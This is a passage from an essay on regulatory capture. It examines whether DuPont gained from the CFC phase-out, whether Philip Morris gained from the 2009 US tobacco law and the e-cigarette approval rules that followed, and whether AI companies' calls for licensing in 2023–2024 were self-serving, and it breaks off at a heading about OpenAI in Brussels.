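Some people have also speculated that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were running out. But according to *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998), the CFC patents had expired in the 1940s. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part in the decision.

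### What DuPont did between 1974 and 1988

When two Californian chemists published the theory of ozone depletion in 1974, DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In a June 1975 newspaper advertisement, it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, quotes a trade magazine from two weeks later in which the company's chairman called the theory "a load of rubbish". DuPont and other producers spent $3–5 million on academic research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont also warned that CFC-related business was worth $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

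In 1975, three years before the aerosol ban, DuPont's customer Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other consumer companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. After the ban, American factories had more capacity than they needed, and CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. CFCs were therefore a poor business well before DuPont turned against them.

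In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to other uses and eventually banning CFCs altogether. DuPont helped found a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. By then DuPont's chemists had identified several replacements, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The National Academy of Sciences soon cut its estimate of future ozone loss from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that they "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". DuPont probably would not have stopped this research if it had been planning all along to profit from a ban by selling substitutes.

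British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that if CFC production kept growing, it would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should not rise further, and in September DuPont announced support for international limits.

DuPont was fairly open about its commercial interest. In its *DuPont position statement on the chlorofluorocarbon/ozone/greenhouse issues* (1986), it complained that neither the market nor regulation had provided "the needed incentives" to commercialise alternatives. It estimated that, with those incentives, large quantities could be on sale in about five years. This is DuPont's own account, but it fits Maxwell and Briscoe's finding that the company had made only limited progress by then. The Europeans were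 probably right that DuPont expected to profit from substitutes, but wrong that it had secretly made a breakthrough.

The EPA wanted CFCs gone within ten years, but DuPont preferred twenty or thirty. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol partly because the alternative was a stricter American law, and it still said publicly that the science did not justify an immediate cut. In March 1988 an international panel, whose only member from industry was McFarland, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already thinned by as much as 6 percent in winter. Within a week DuPont said it would stop making CFCs entirely.

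### Scientific and commercial explanations

DuPont said it had followed the evidence. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont official, told Congress that nobody that week had discussed "what effect this decision could have on the financial end of the business". This is hard to take at face value, because Maxwell and Briscoe report that the vice-president for external affairs argued for announcing first so that a competitor would not do so and get the credit. They also think DuPont made the important commercial decision in 1986. The common CFCs were cheap bulk chemicals that DuPont had to sell to large customers at a discount, while substitutes would be specialised products with high prices and few competitors.

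The diplomats gave more weight to scientific discovery and environmental concern. Benedick's *Ozone Diplomacy* describes how negotiators had to respond to major, unexpected findings as they added chemicals to the treaty and brought its deadlines forward. The timing of DuPont's decisions favours this view. Since the late 1970s, the common CFCs had earned only modest profits and DuPont had known of possible substitutes. Those facts alone can't explain why the company dropped its research when estimates of ozone loss fell, changed its policy after the ozone hole appeared, and announced a complete phase-out within days of the panel's report. New executives with new values don't explain the early changes of strategy either, since Smith finds that DuPont's management stayed the same through them.

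But each finding also made regulation more or less likely. Steed and the director of the Alliance believed in 1986 that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont would have behaved in much the same way whether it cared only about the law or only about ozone. I think the scientific evidence and the threat of regulation best explain when DuPont moved, and its commercial interests best explain which rules it wanted. Maxwell and Briscoe likewise conclude that science, politics and profit were all necessary to the treaty, though their account relies partly on interviews with DuPont officials, who had reason to remember their own motives favorably.

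### Who sold the substitutes

Two families of chemicals replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still contain chlorine but do less damage to ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine. Both were difficult to make, and at first only a few large companies in rich countries could make them. Each company planned to specialise in particular compounds, which would limit competition between them.

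Developing countries complained about this at the London negotiations of 1990. Industrialised countries agreed to set up a fund to help them and promised easier access to the technology, but rejected any rule forcing companies to license it. Yandle's advice to look at the details of a rule applies here. Protecting the ozone layer did not require DuPont to keep exclusive control of its processes, although the company might have invested less in them without that control.

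Producers projected that substitutes would cost five to ten times as much as the common CFCs, though the prices customers eventually paid may have been quite different. Maxwell and Briscoe judge that the big producers won and that small ones, especially in developing countries, were the main losers, but they don't count how many of these closed or measure how much business they lost. Benedick describes a black market in banned CFCs, so some buyers evidently still preferred the old chemicals. The charge that the treaty favoured incumbents is very plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly about who could make the new products.

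Some of DuPont's plans did not work out. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or changed the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business as a result. One environmental manager said his industry preferred "moving at our own pace" to waiting for a DuPont product.

Environmental groups caused DuPont more trouble. At their urging, Congress imposed a windfall profits tax on CFCs and limits on HCFCs, including an eventual ban on the most widely used one. DuPont had planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, and it argued that even the prospect of limits would discourage investment. Maxwell and Briscoe call its partnership with environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy", much like Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. The charge of an alliance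 is true to that extent, but these campaigners had opposed DuPont before 1986 and soon opposed it again. DuPont did not control them, and nothing in this history suggests that it paid them.

Congress and President George H. W. Bush also brought forward the American deadlines. Bush moved the end of CFC production from 2000 to the end of 1995. Maxwell and Briscoe list the faster timetable among the measures that hurt DuPont, but they report that in 1991 its executives had encouraged the EPA to speed up the phase-out. By then DuPont had invested in substitutes and wanted customers to switch.

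### How the rule could pay DuPont and still work

Suppose a company sells 100 million pounds of a coolant a year at 60 cents a pound and makes 3 cents of profit on each pound, or $3 million in total. A ban then forces its customers to switch to a substitute that sells for $4.20 a pound and earns the company 60 cents a pound. Even if it sells only half as much, it earns $30 million. A refrigerator containing half a pound of coolant costs $1.80 more to make, so hardly anyone stops buying refrigerators. These figures are invented, but Maxwell and Briscoe also stress that coolant was a very small part of the cost of the finished product.

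DuPont could not get this result alone. If it stopped selling the old coolant, its customers would buy it from a competitor that still charged 60 cents. It needed a rule that bound every producer, and the rule had to be international if foreign competitors could supply the same markets. DuPont's support for the protocol depended on assurances that it would not give European producers an advantage. In Salop and Scheffman's model, competitors stay in business with higher costs, but here a competitor that could not make the substitute would have nothing to sell once the old coolant was phased out.

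Replacing the old chemical produces both the environmental benefit and the company's profit, so neither has to reduce the other. A gradual phase-out can also raise profits on the old product, because limiting supply raises its price but not the cost of making it. Congress aimed its windfall tax at that profit without having to allow more CFC emissions. Compulsory licensing might similarly have helped small producers without weakening the treaty.

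For the same reason, DuPont's gains don't establish capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, which requires the industry to have moved policy away from the public interest. DuPont's resistance before 1986 and its attempts to slow the phase-out and protect HCFCs are better candidates. But the lower estimates of ozone loss and a president hostile to regulation may have prevented new rules in the early 1980s without much help from DuPont.

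### The same strategy with hydrofluorocarbons

HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Their use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year in 2016, mainly because they were replacing CFCs and HCFCs, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). That October, governments extended the Montreal Protocol to cover them. Most rich countries must cut production and consumption by 85 percent by 2036, and most developing countries by 80 percent by 2045. Worldwide production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

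MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* reports that DuPont had also supported a phase-out of HFCs. Michael Parr, who handled advocacy for its fluorochemicals business, explained that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". This unusually frank statement of motive fits both phase-outs, but it doesn't show that the HFC phase-out raised DuPont's profits or drove out smaller competitors. Some measures the Ozone Secretariat now recommends, such as shading buildings and using fans, would reduce demand for any company's coolant.

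### The recovery of the ozone layer

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of these substances in the stratosphere over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the ozone hole. The decline is slow because CFCs last so long. The 2022 international scientific assessment, whose next full edition is due at the end of 2026, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stayed the same.

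The size of the hole in any one year is weak evidence about this trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992, but NOAA reports that the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. An unusually powerful ring of winds around Antarctica caused the increase. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

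The protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that companies use as ingredients for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from this use are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that these emissions, together with space debris, could postpone the recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

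## The 2009 US tobacco law and Philip Morris

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, opposed regulation before supporting it, much as DuPont resisted limits on its own product for more than a decade before endorsing them. In the 1990s the cigarette industry fought the FDA's first attempt to regulate tobacco. By 2004 both Philip Morris and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading anti-smoking group, backed a bill to give the agency that power. President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act on June 22, 2009. Rival cigarette makers said the law would shield Philip Morris from competition, and some anti-smoking researchers agreed.

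### How campaigners and a cigarette company came to back one bill

The FDA issued rules on tobacco marketing in 1996, but the Supreme Court decided in 2000 that Congress had not given the agency authority over tobacco. By then Philip Morris had its own reasons to want a settlement. In late 1997 it faced lawsuits from many states over the cost of treating sick smokers, a collapse in the public's opinion of it, and the threat of a severe federal law. Its new chief executive, Mike Szymanczyk, argued that the company was "out of alignment" with society, according to *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, a study of its internal documents.

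Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, describe Philip Morris's eleven-year plan, begun in 1996, to restore its reputation, and quote a 1998 company legal paper that set out what "reasonable" FDA authority would look like. Adults would go on accepting the inherent risks of smoking, and the government would make sure that companies added no further risks and that smokers knew about the existing ones. Glantz and his co-authors suspect that the company hoped to pass some of its legal liability to the government. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* reports that a 1999 presentation called it "desirable to work with regulators" on some scientific questions, although the industry was still fighting the FDA in court. These papers are strong evidence that Philip Morris saw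 advantages in regulation, but they deal mostly with reputation and lawsuits, and much less with shutting out competitors.

The campaigners wanted FDA authority and believed they could not get it without the company. A bill passed the Senate in 2004 but died in the House. Republican leaders there blocked it again two years before Democrats took control. *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, a briefing for Congress (Redhead and Burrows, 2007), describes the bill as the result of months of negotiations in which lawmakers tried to balance the interests of public health groups and Philip Morris. According to SourceWatch's *FDA regulation of tobacco legislation*, lobbyists for Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, were circulating summaries of the 2007 version before it was introduced. An anti-smoking foundation paid for SourceWatch's tobacco pages, but the claim fits the history of negotiations.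 The final version passed the Senate by 79 to 17 and the House by 307 to 97.

The alliance charge is therefore true here in a way it was not for the nuclear campaigners. Both partners openly supported the bill, and the company helped shape it. There is no similar evidence for the funding charge. Even Glantz and his co-authors, who thought the health groups had made a serious mistake, did not suggest that Philip Morris had paid them to make it.

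### The "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

*Cigarette makers split as tobacco wars resume*, an NBC News story from early 2007, reports that "some" were calling the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's main brand. It doesn't say who invented the name, but Philip Morris's rivals were making the same complaint. Reynolds American, the maker of Camel and Kool, said that the bill "restricts our ability to compete". A spokesman for Reynolds's tobacco company called it "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades" in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*.

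Financial analysts largely agreed. Philip Morris had half the market, so it could absorb the cost of regulation more easily than its competitors, and limits on advertising would make it harder for a smaller brand to catch up. One analyst said Reynolds didn't want market shares frozen with Camel at 10 percent. Reynolds's other objection had nothing to do with Marlboro and amounted to a complaint that the law might work too well. A spokesman said the company could accept the FDA as a regulator, but not if the agency could change cigarettes so much that smokers no longer wanted them.

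The public-health critics had the opposite worry. Glantz and colleagues thought that even an ideal law would benefit Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and it was the market leader, but they were more concerned that this law was weak. In 1965 Congress required warning labels on cigarette packs, and in exchange the companies got a ban on state and local advertising rules and a useful defence in court, that smokers had been warned. In 1970 health advocates helped get cigarette advertisements off television and radio. The companies advertised elsewhere, and broadcasters no longer had to run free anti-smoking messages in reply, which had been affecting people more than the advertisements had.

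Glantz and his co-authors also objected to giving the industry three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific committee for tobacco. A federal judge had ruled in 2006 that Philip Morris and other companies had broken racketeering law and had used an earlier government committee to obstruct research on the harm from cigarettes. An appeals court upheld the ruling three weeks before Congress passed the law. The critics thought that this decision and the 2008 election had made a better bargain possible, and that the campaigners were still defending terms they had negotiated when Republicans looked likely to run Washington for years. The critics may have been right, though nobody can know whether a tougher bill would have passed.

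### The clauses that protected the leader and the clauses that hurt it

The most valuable protection was the cut-off date of February 15, 2007, the day lawmakers reintroduced the bill. Any tobacco product on sale that day could stay on sale without the FDA's approval. A company could also launch a new cigarette by showing that it was "substantially equivalent" to one from before the cut-off, meaning that the two had the same characteristics or that their differences raised no new questions about public health. Products launched in the 21 months after the law took effect could stay on the market while the FDA made the comparison. Any other product needed full pre-market approval, and the applicant had to show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health".

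An established company has an advantage in the comparison test because it already has the recipes and test results for its own old cigarettes. A newcomer can compare its product with another company's cigarette, but it has to find out what that cigarette contains. Still, the cut-off protected every company with products on the market in 2007, including Reynolds and dozens of small makers of cheap cigarettes. It favoured Philip Morris mainly because it was likely to freeze a market that Philip Morris led.

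The law restored the FDA's 1996 restrictions on marketing to young people and let the agency add more. These advertising limits probably helped Philip Morris, the market leader, because nearly every smoker already knew its Marlboro brand.

The menthol exemption is harder to classify. Congress banned strawberry, chocolate and many other flavours in cigarettes but not menthol. Joel Nitzkin, a public health doctor, told Democracy Now! that Congress spared menthol because Philip Morris objected that a ban would eliminate 28 percent of its sales. That figure is close to menthol's share of all cigarettes sold at the time, and Nitzkin named Lorillard and Reynolds as the competitors from which Philip Morris hoped to win menthol smokers. The exemption therefore protected the industry, and Philip Morris's rivals had more to lose from a ban than it did. If Nitzkin is right about its origin, the exemption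 is an example of weakening capture. The same is true of the clauses that forbid the FDA to ban cigarettes or cut nicotine to zero, and of the clause that stops states from setting their own standards for tobacco products.

Other clauses were bad for Philip Morris. The FDA could order companies to remove harmful ingredients and reduce nicotine to any level above zero. States regained the power to restrict cigarette advertising. Companies had to stop calling cigarettes "light" or "mild", so Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold. Companies also fund the FDA's tobacco work in proportion to their market share, so the largest pays the most, unlike with a fixed compliance cost. Packs were to carry large graphic warnings on the front and back. Szymanczyk endorsed the bill but complained that parts of it could restrict truthful communication with customers.

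The cut-off date that protected established companies applied automatically, while most of the clauses that could hurt sales depended on new FDA rules, and companies could challenge each rule in court. American cigarette packs still have no graphic warnings. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a further delay to the rule requiring them because the FDA had probably exceeded its authority by writing two new warnings, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*. The agency proposed a ban on menthol in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Glantz and his co-authors had correctly predicted years of lawsuits.

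### Cigarettes since 2009

The law did not give Philip Morris a monopoly, and any prediction that the company would pull away from its rivals was wrong. It had about half of the American cigarette market in 2007. In the third quarter of 2026, Marlboro's share of retail sales was 39.5 percent, one percentage point lower than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Altria Q3 2026* (2026). With its other brands, the company has roughly 45 percent. Its share might have fallen further without the law, but no similar market without the law exists for comparison.

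Small makers have been gaining market share. Altria's *Q2 2026 Earnings* (2026) shows that discount brands from companies other than the three largest held 16.0 percent of the market, up 0.7 points in a year. Many of these companies were selling cigarettes before 2007, so the gain is evidence that small firms can grow under the law, but not that new ones can enter the market. The growth can't be credited to the law, either. A pack of Marlboro cost $10.15 on average, 60 cents more than a year before, and Altria attributes smokers' shift towards cheaper brands to petrol prices and general inflation.

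Those prices support the effect charge better than market share does. In the first nine months of 2026, Altria kept 64.8 percent of its revenue from smoked products as adjusted operating income, according to AlphaSense's *Altria Group Inc Earnings* (2026). A company can earn that much only if competitors cannot easily undercut it. The law may well contribute by making it hard to launch a new cigarette, but addiction and brand loyalty let cigarette makers raise prices long before 2009.

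About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 21 percent in 2009. The FDA (2026) says that more than 25 million Americans still smoke, or roughly one adult in ten. The smoking rate therefore fell by about half a percentage point a year before the law and slightly faster after it.

It is hard to credit the law with much of this decline, most of which continues an older trend. The federal tax on a pack rose by 62 cents in April 2009, two months before the law passed, and state taxes now average $2.02. Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in 2019. The 2009 law's strongest measures, graphic warnings and the power to reduce nicotine, have not yet affected any cigarettes on sale. Its marketing restrictions may have kept some teenagers from starting, but the national figures can't show how many.

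Many smokers also switched to vaping. Altria's executives told investors that cigarette sales across the industry fell by about 5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the fourth consecutive quarter in which the decline slowed. They attributed the slowdown mainly to fewer smokers moving to illegal disposable e-cigarettes, according to AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Altria Group Inc Earnings Call* (2026). If Altria is right, e-cigarettes that the law prohibits have done a good deal to reduce smoking, which was the law's purpose.

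### Pre-market approval for e-cigarettes

In 2016 the FDA extended the law to e-cigarettes. Hardly any had been on sale in the United States in February 2007, so the cut-off date and the comparison test were almost no use to their makers, and nearly every product needed full approval. It's very unlikely that anyone negotiating the bill planned this, because there was almost no e-cigarette industry to shut out at the time.

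By the September 2020 deadline, companies had applied for more than 6.5 million products, with each combination of flavour, nicotine strength and bottle size counted separately. An applicant has to show that its product will benefit public health overall, which in practice means helping adults to stop smoking without attracting teenagers. Such evidence is expensive to produce. For its new JUUL2 device, Juul Labs showed that between 28.4 and 49.3 percent of users of the menthol pod had completely stopped smoking cigarettes after six weeks, according to Clearing the Air's *FDA authorises JUUL2 as second vape with age-gating technology* (2026).

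The FDA had refused more than a million products by October 2021, when it authorised its first, a tobacco-flavoured device from Reynolds, as *FDA authorizes first e-cigarette but only allows tobacco flavors* (2021) reports. In the middle of 2024 every authorised e-cigarette still came from a company that a cigarette maker owned, according to the trade site Vaping360. Since then the FDA has let in two companies that don't sell cigarettes:

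| Brand | Owner | Sells cigarettes? | First authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vuse | British American Tobacco, through Reynolds | Yes | 2021 |
| Logic | Japan Tobacco | Yes | 2022 |
| NJOY | Altria | Yes | 2022 |
| Juul | Juul Labs | No | 2025 |
| Glas | Glas Inc. | No | 2026 |

NJOY was independent when it won authorisation, and Altria bought it the following year, presumably in large part for that authorisation. Truth Initiative's *The majority of e-cigarettes on the market are illegal* (2026) counted 39 authorised products in January 2026. By May there were 45, according to HealthDay (2026), and the six Glas products on the FDA's list would account for the whole increase. The FDA authorised JUUL2 on August 28.

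The FDA authorized Glas's e-cigarettes partly because the device works only near a phone belonging to an adult who has proved their age with a government document. Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* that smokers who tried Glas products were much more likely to switch completely, but that the mango and blueberry flavours did not do significantly better than tobacco flavour. Juul and NJOY had needed to show such a difference for menthol, but the FDA excused Glas because it thought young people were unlikely to get past the lock. The decision gives newcomers another way into the market if they can build or license a lock of their own.

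Companies whose products the FDA had refused went to court. In April 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that the agency had unfairly changed its demands for evidence after companies had applied. In June it ruled in a second case, brought by Reynolds, that shops wanting to sell a refused product could also sue, which lets manufacturers join with retailers and choose a friendlier court. But on August 19, 2026, a federal appeals court found that the FDA's repeated refusals of flavoured products amounted to a new rule, which the agency should have opened to public comment, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*. Anderson (2026), in *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*, writes that the refusals covered more than 1.2 million products and that the court called the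 agency's standard a "de facto ban".

Small companies had a similar complaint about nicotine pouches, which users place under the lip. In June 2026 a Florida judge found that the FDA had probably acted illegally by demanding costly tests without analysing their effect on small businesses, according to Law360's *FDA Rule For Nicotine Pouches Likely Flawed, Judge Says*.

Until 2025, the claim that the law favoured incumbents in effect was right about the legal market. Cigarette companies could pay for the studies and wait for years, and most of their smaller competitors could not. The claim held even though some of the refused products would have failed any sensible standard, because their makers had little evidence that sweet flavours helped adults more than they attracted children.

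### Sellers who never applied

Altria's chief executive told investors in early 2026 that illicit products made up more than 70 percent of e-cigarette sales, CSP Daily News reports. Most are flavoured disposables, many of them from China. Altria has a reason to stress how common these products are, because it wants the government to act against them, but Truth Initiative, an anti-smoking group, also finds that they dominate the market.

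An approval rule raises the costs of the companies that obey it. In an invented example, an e-cigarette costs $4 to make, and a legal company has to recover another $2 on each one for studies and applications. An importer that ignores the rule avoids the extra $2 but risks having its stock seized. If customs officers seize 5 percent, each device the importer sells has cost it $4.21. They would have to seize a third of its stock to raise that cost to the legal company's $6. Fines and shopkeepers' fear of getting caught would also reduce the importer's advantage. But the importer can sell mango and bubblegum flavours years before a legal company gets permission for them, if it ever does.

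The rule seriously damaged small e-cigarette companies that applied and lost, but the cigarette companies did not get most of their customers. Sellers who had never applied took them instead. The effect charge treats harm to small companies and gain to the incumbents as the same thing. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant firm profits when its rivals' costs rise, but here the most successful rivals were those whose costs had hardly risen.

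The large tobacco companies are now challenging the system that was supposed to protect them. In September 2026 subsidiaries of Altria and Reynolds were in court to overturn the FDA's approval rule, arguing that illegal Chinese products had flooded the market while their own waited years for a decision, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. The law gives the agency 180 days to decide, and Altria's subsidiaries want their products to stay on sale whenever a review takes longer. The FDA has since said it plans to rewrite the rule.

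The FDA had already loosened its policy in May, when it published guidance that lets companies launch certain e-cigarettes and pouches before it has finished reviewing them. Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that some of the officials responsible for enforcement learned of the guidance the night before. The guidance followed months of complaints about the agency's commissioner from industry lobbyists close to the White House. This looks like capture that weakens regulation, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the lobbyists caused the change. Paediatricians, parents and health groups sued in July to stop the policy, Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance* reports. Altria welcomed the policy for distinguishing products in the late stages of review from those whose makers had evaded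 review. A company must still be able to afford a serious application to benefit, so even the looser policy suits large firms better than small ones.

Enforcement could restore some of the protection the approval rule nominally gives. Federal agencies seized more than $250 million of illicit products in the second quarter of 2026. Altria estimates that the number of adult vapers fell by a million in the year to September, to about 20 million, mainly because fewer people were using illegal products. Altria currently has no e-cigarette on sale. It withdrew NJOY's main device in 2025 after losing a patent dispute with Juul and has given no date for its return. For now, a crackdown on illegal vapes benefits Altria mainly because more people keep buying its cigarettes.

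## Calls for AI licensing and California's vetoed bill SB 1047, 2023–2024

OpenAI asked for regulation six months after it released ChatGPT, much sooner than Philip Morris, which did so only after years of lawsuits. On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that developers of the most powerful AI systems should need a licence from a new federal agency, which could revoke it and enforce safety standards. This would have been pre-market approval, the kind of rule that is usually hardest on newcomers. Altman also said that the rules should not slow down small companies or open-source projects, and a few days later OpenAI proposed exempting models below a certain level of capability.

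Altman's testimony impressed the senators. The law firm Pillsbury lists three Democrats and a Republican among those who supported a new agency. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, called Altman "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, which argued that the licensing plan was premature. Congress never created the agency. When Altman testified again in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

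Two weeks after the first hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory), and hundreds of academics signed it. The statement did not mention licensing or any other law, but critics soon treated it and Altman's proposal as parts of one campaign.

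### Andreessen, Ng and LeCun

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups, made the accusation first. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he applied Yandle's distinction between bootleggers and Baptists to AI. The Baptists sincerely believe that AI may destroy humanity, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel that protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen argued that the Baptists provide cover for the bootleggers even when the Baptists are right. His argument combines the alliance charge with the effect charge.

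Andreessen also wrote that anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger". Yandle's bootleggers profit from the rule itself, whereas a university researcher draws the same salary whether or not Congress licenses AI. The writer Alan Jacobs, in his notes on the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen offered as evidence and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI as well as some dangers.

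To argue that regulation helps incumbents, Andreessen cited the Dodd-Frank Act, after which the largest American banks grew larger. But American banks had been merging for decades before it passed in 2010, so their growth alone doesn't show what the law did.

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman, said that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want open-source rivals (SiliconANGLE, *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction*, 2023). This accusation was harsher than the alliance charge because Ng claimed the companies were the source of the fear. He also made the effect charge, saying that licensing would "crush innovation", though he favoured "thoughtful regulation".

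Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. His resignation is good evidence that Google was not directing him, but it is little help in judging the companies' own executives, for whom Altman's record is more relevant. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He therefore did not invent the fear to protect ChatGPT, though he could still have found it commercially useful in 2023.

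On October 29, 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in a post reproduced by DailyAI that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He told Hinton and fellow researcher Yoshua Bengio that they were giving "ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research. This is the alliance charge, because it presents the academics as useful to the companies but not employed by them. LeCun also predicted that a few companies would control AI if governments regulated open-source AI out of existence.

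Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He said he worried about risks ranging from misinformation to systems that people could not control, and that it was better to discuss regulation before the worst of them arrived. Even if those risks are real, LeCun could still be right about who would control the market.

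The accusers had interests of their own. Meta's Llama models were open-weight, meaning that Meta gave away their trained parameters for anyone with the hardware to run, and a licensing law might have stopped it. Andreessen's firm backed start-ups that would have needed licences or free models. It had also reportedly bought OpenAI shares that spring, so it stood to gain something from a cartel too. These interests don't make the accusers' prediction wrong, but nobody could test it in 2023 because there was no bill to check it against.

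### The money behind AI policy staff

Some evidence for the funding charge came in October 2023, when Politico reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers across Washington. The foundation's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Both are associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe.

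In 2022, Open Philanthropy listed its first 15 fellows, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. The programme then became a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. A 1970 law allows such nonprofits to pay the salaries of people working in government offices, and Horizon paid most of its fellows $105,000 a year.

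Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had always run the programme independently of Open Philanthropy, that Horizon took no policy positions, and that it refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. The fellows and their host offices decided what to work on.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine of the nonprofit's fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. But Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", which he called a conflict of interest.

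Stretton's objection is partly right. A donor with strong views about AI was paying people who advised on AI, and the fellows could know what the donor thought without being given instructions. But the donor was a foundation, not part of the AI industry. Some fellows had worked for large AI companies, and Zwetsloot had spent a few months at OpenAI as a contractor, though he said former employees were sometimes among the companies' sharper critics.

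The foundation had financial ties to AI companies. It committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit, and received a seat on its board. That commitment doesn't support the funding charge, which is about money coming from AI companies, not going to them. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic, which gave him a possible motive to favour it. But his fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company employed LeCun and later opposed California's bill.

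Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* uses tax filings to list about $30 million in gifts to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Almost $18 million of that is impossible to trace because it came through funds that pass on donations without publicly naming the original donor. An AI company or its executives could have given some of it, but nobody has shown that they did.

There is better evidence that the foundation's grantees influenced policy. The think tank CSET, where Zwetsloot had worked, received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. One of its project directors, Ben Buchanan, became an AI adviser in the Biden White House. His university kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed it every month. In October 2023 Jason Matheny, who had founded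 CSET and then ran the RAND Corporation, told colleagues that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a coming White House order.

These controls limited sales of advanced chips to China. They hurt Nvidia, the dominant chip maker, but also held back Chinese competitors of American AI laboratories. To prove the funding charge, an accuser would have to show that the laboratories had directed this work, but the money traces back to philanthropists with their own views about AI.

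### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

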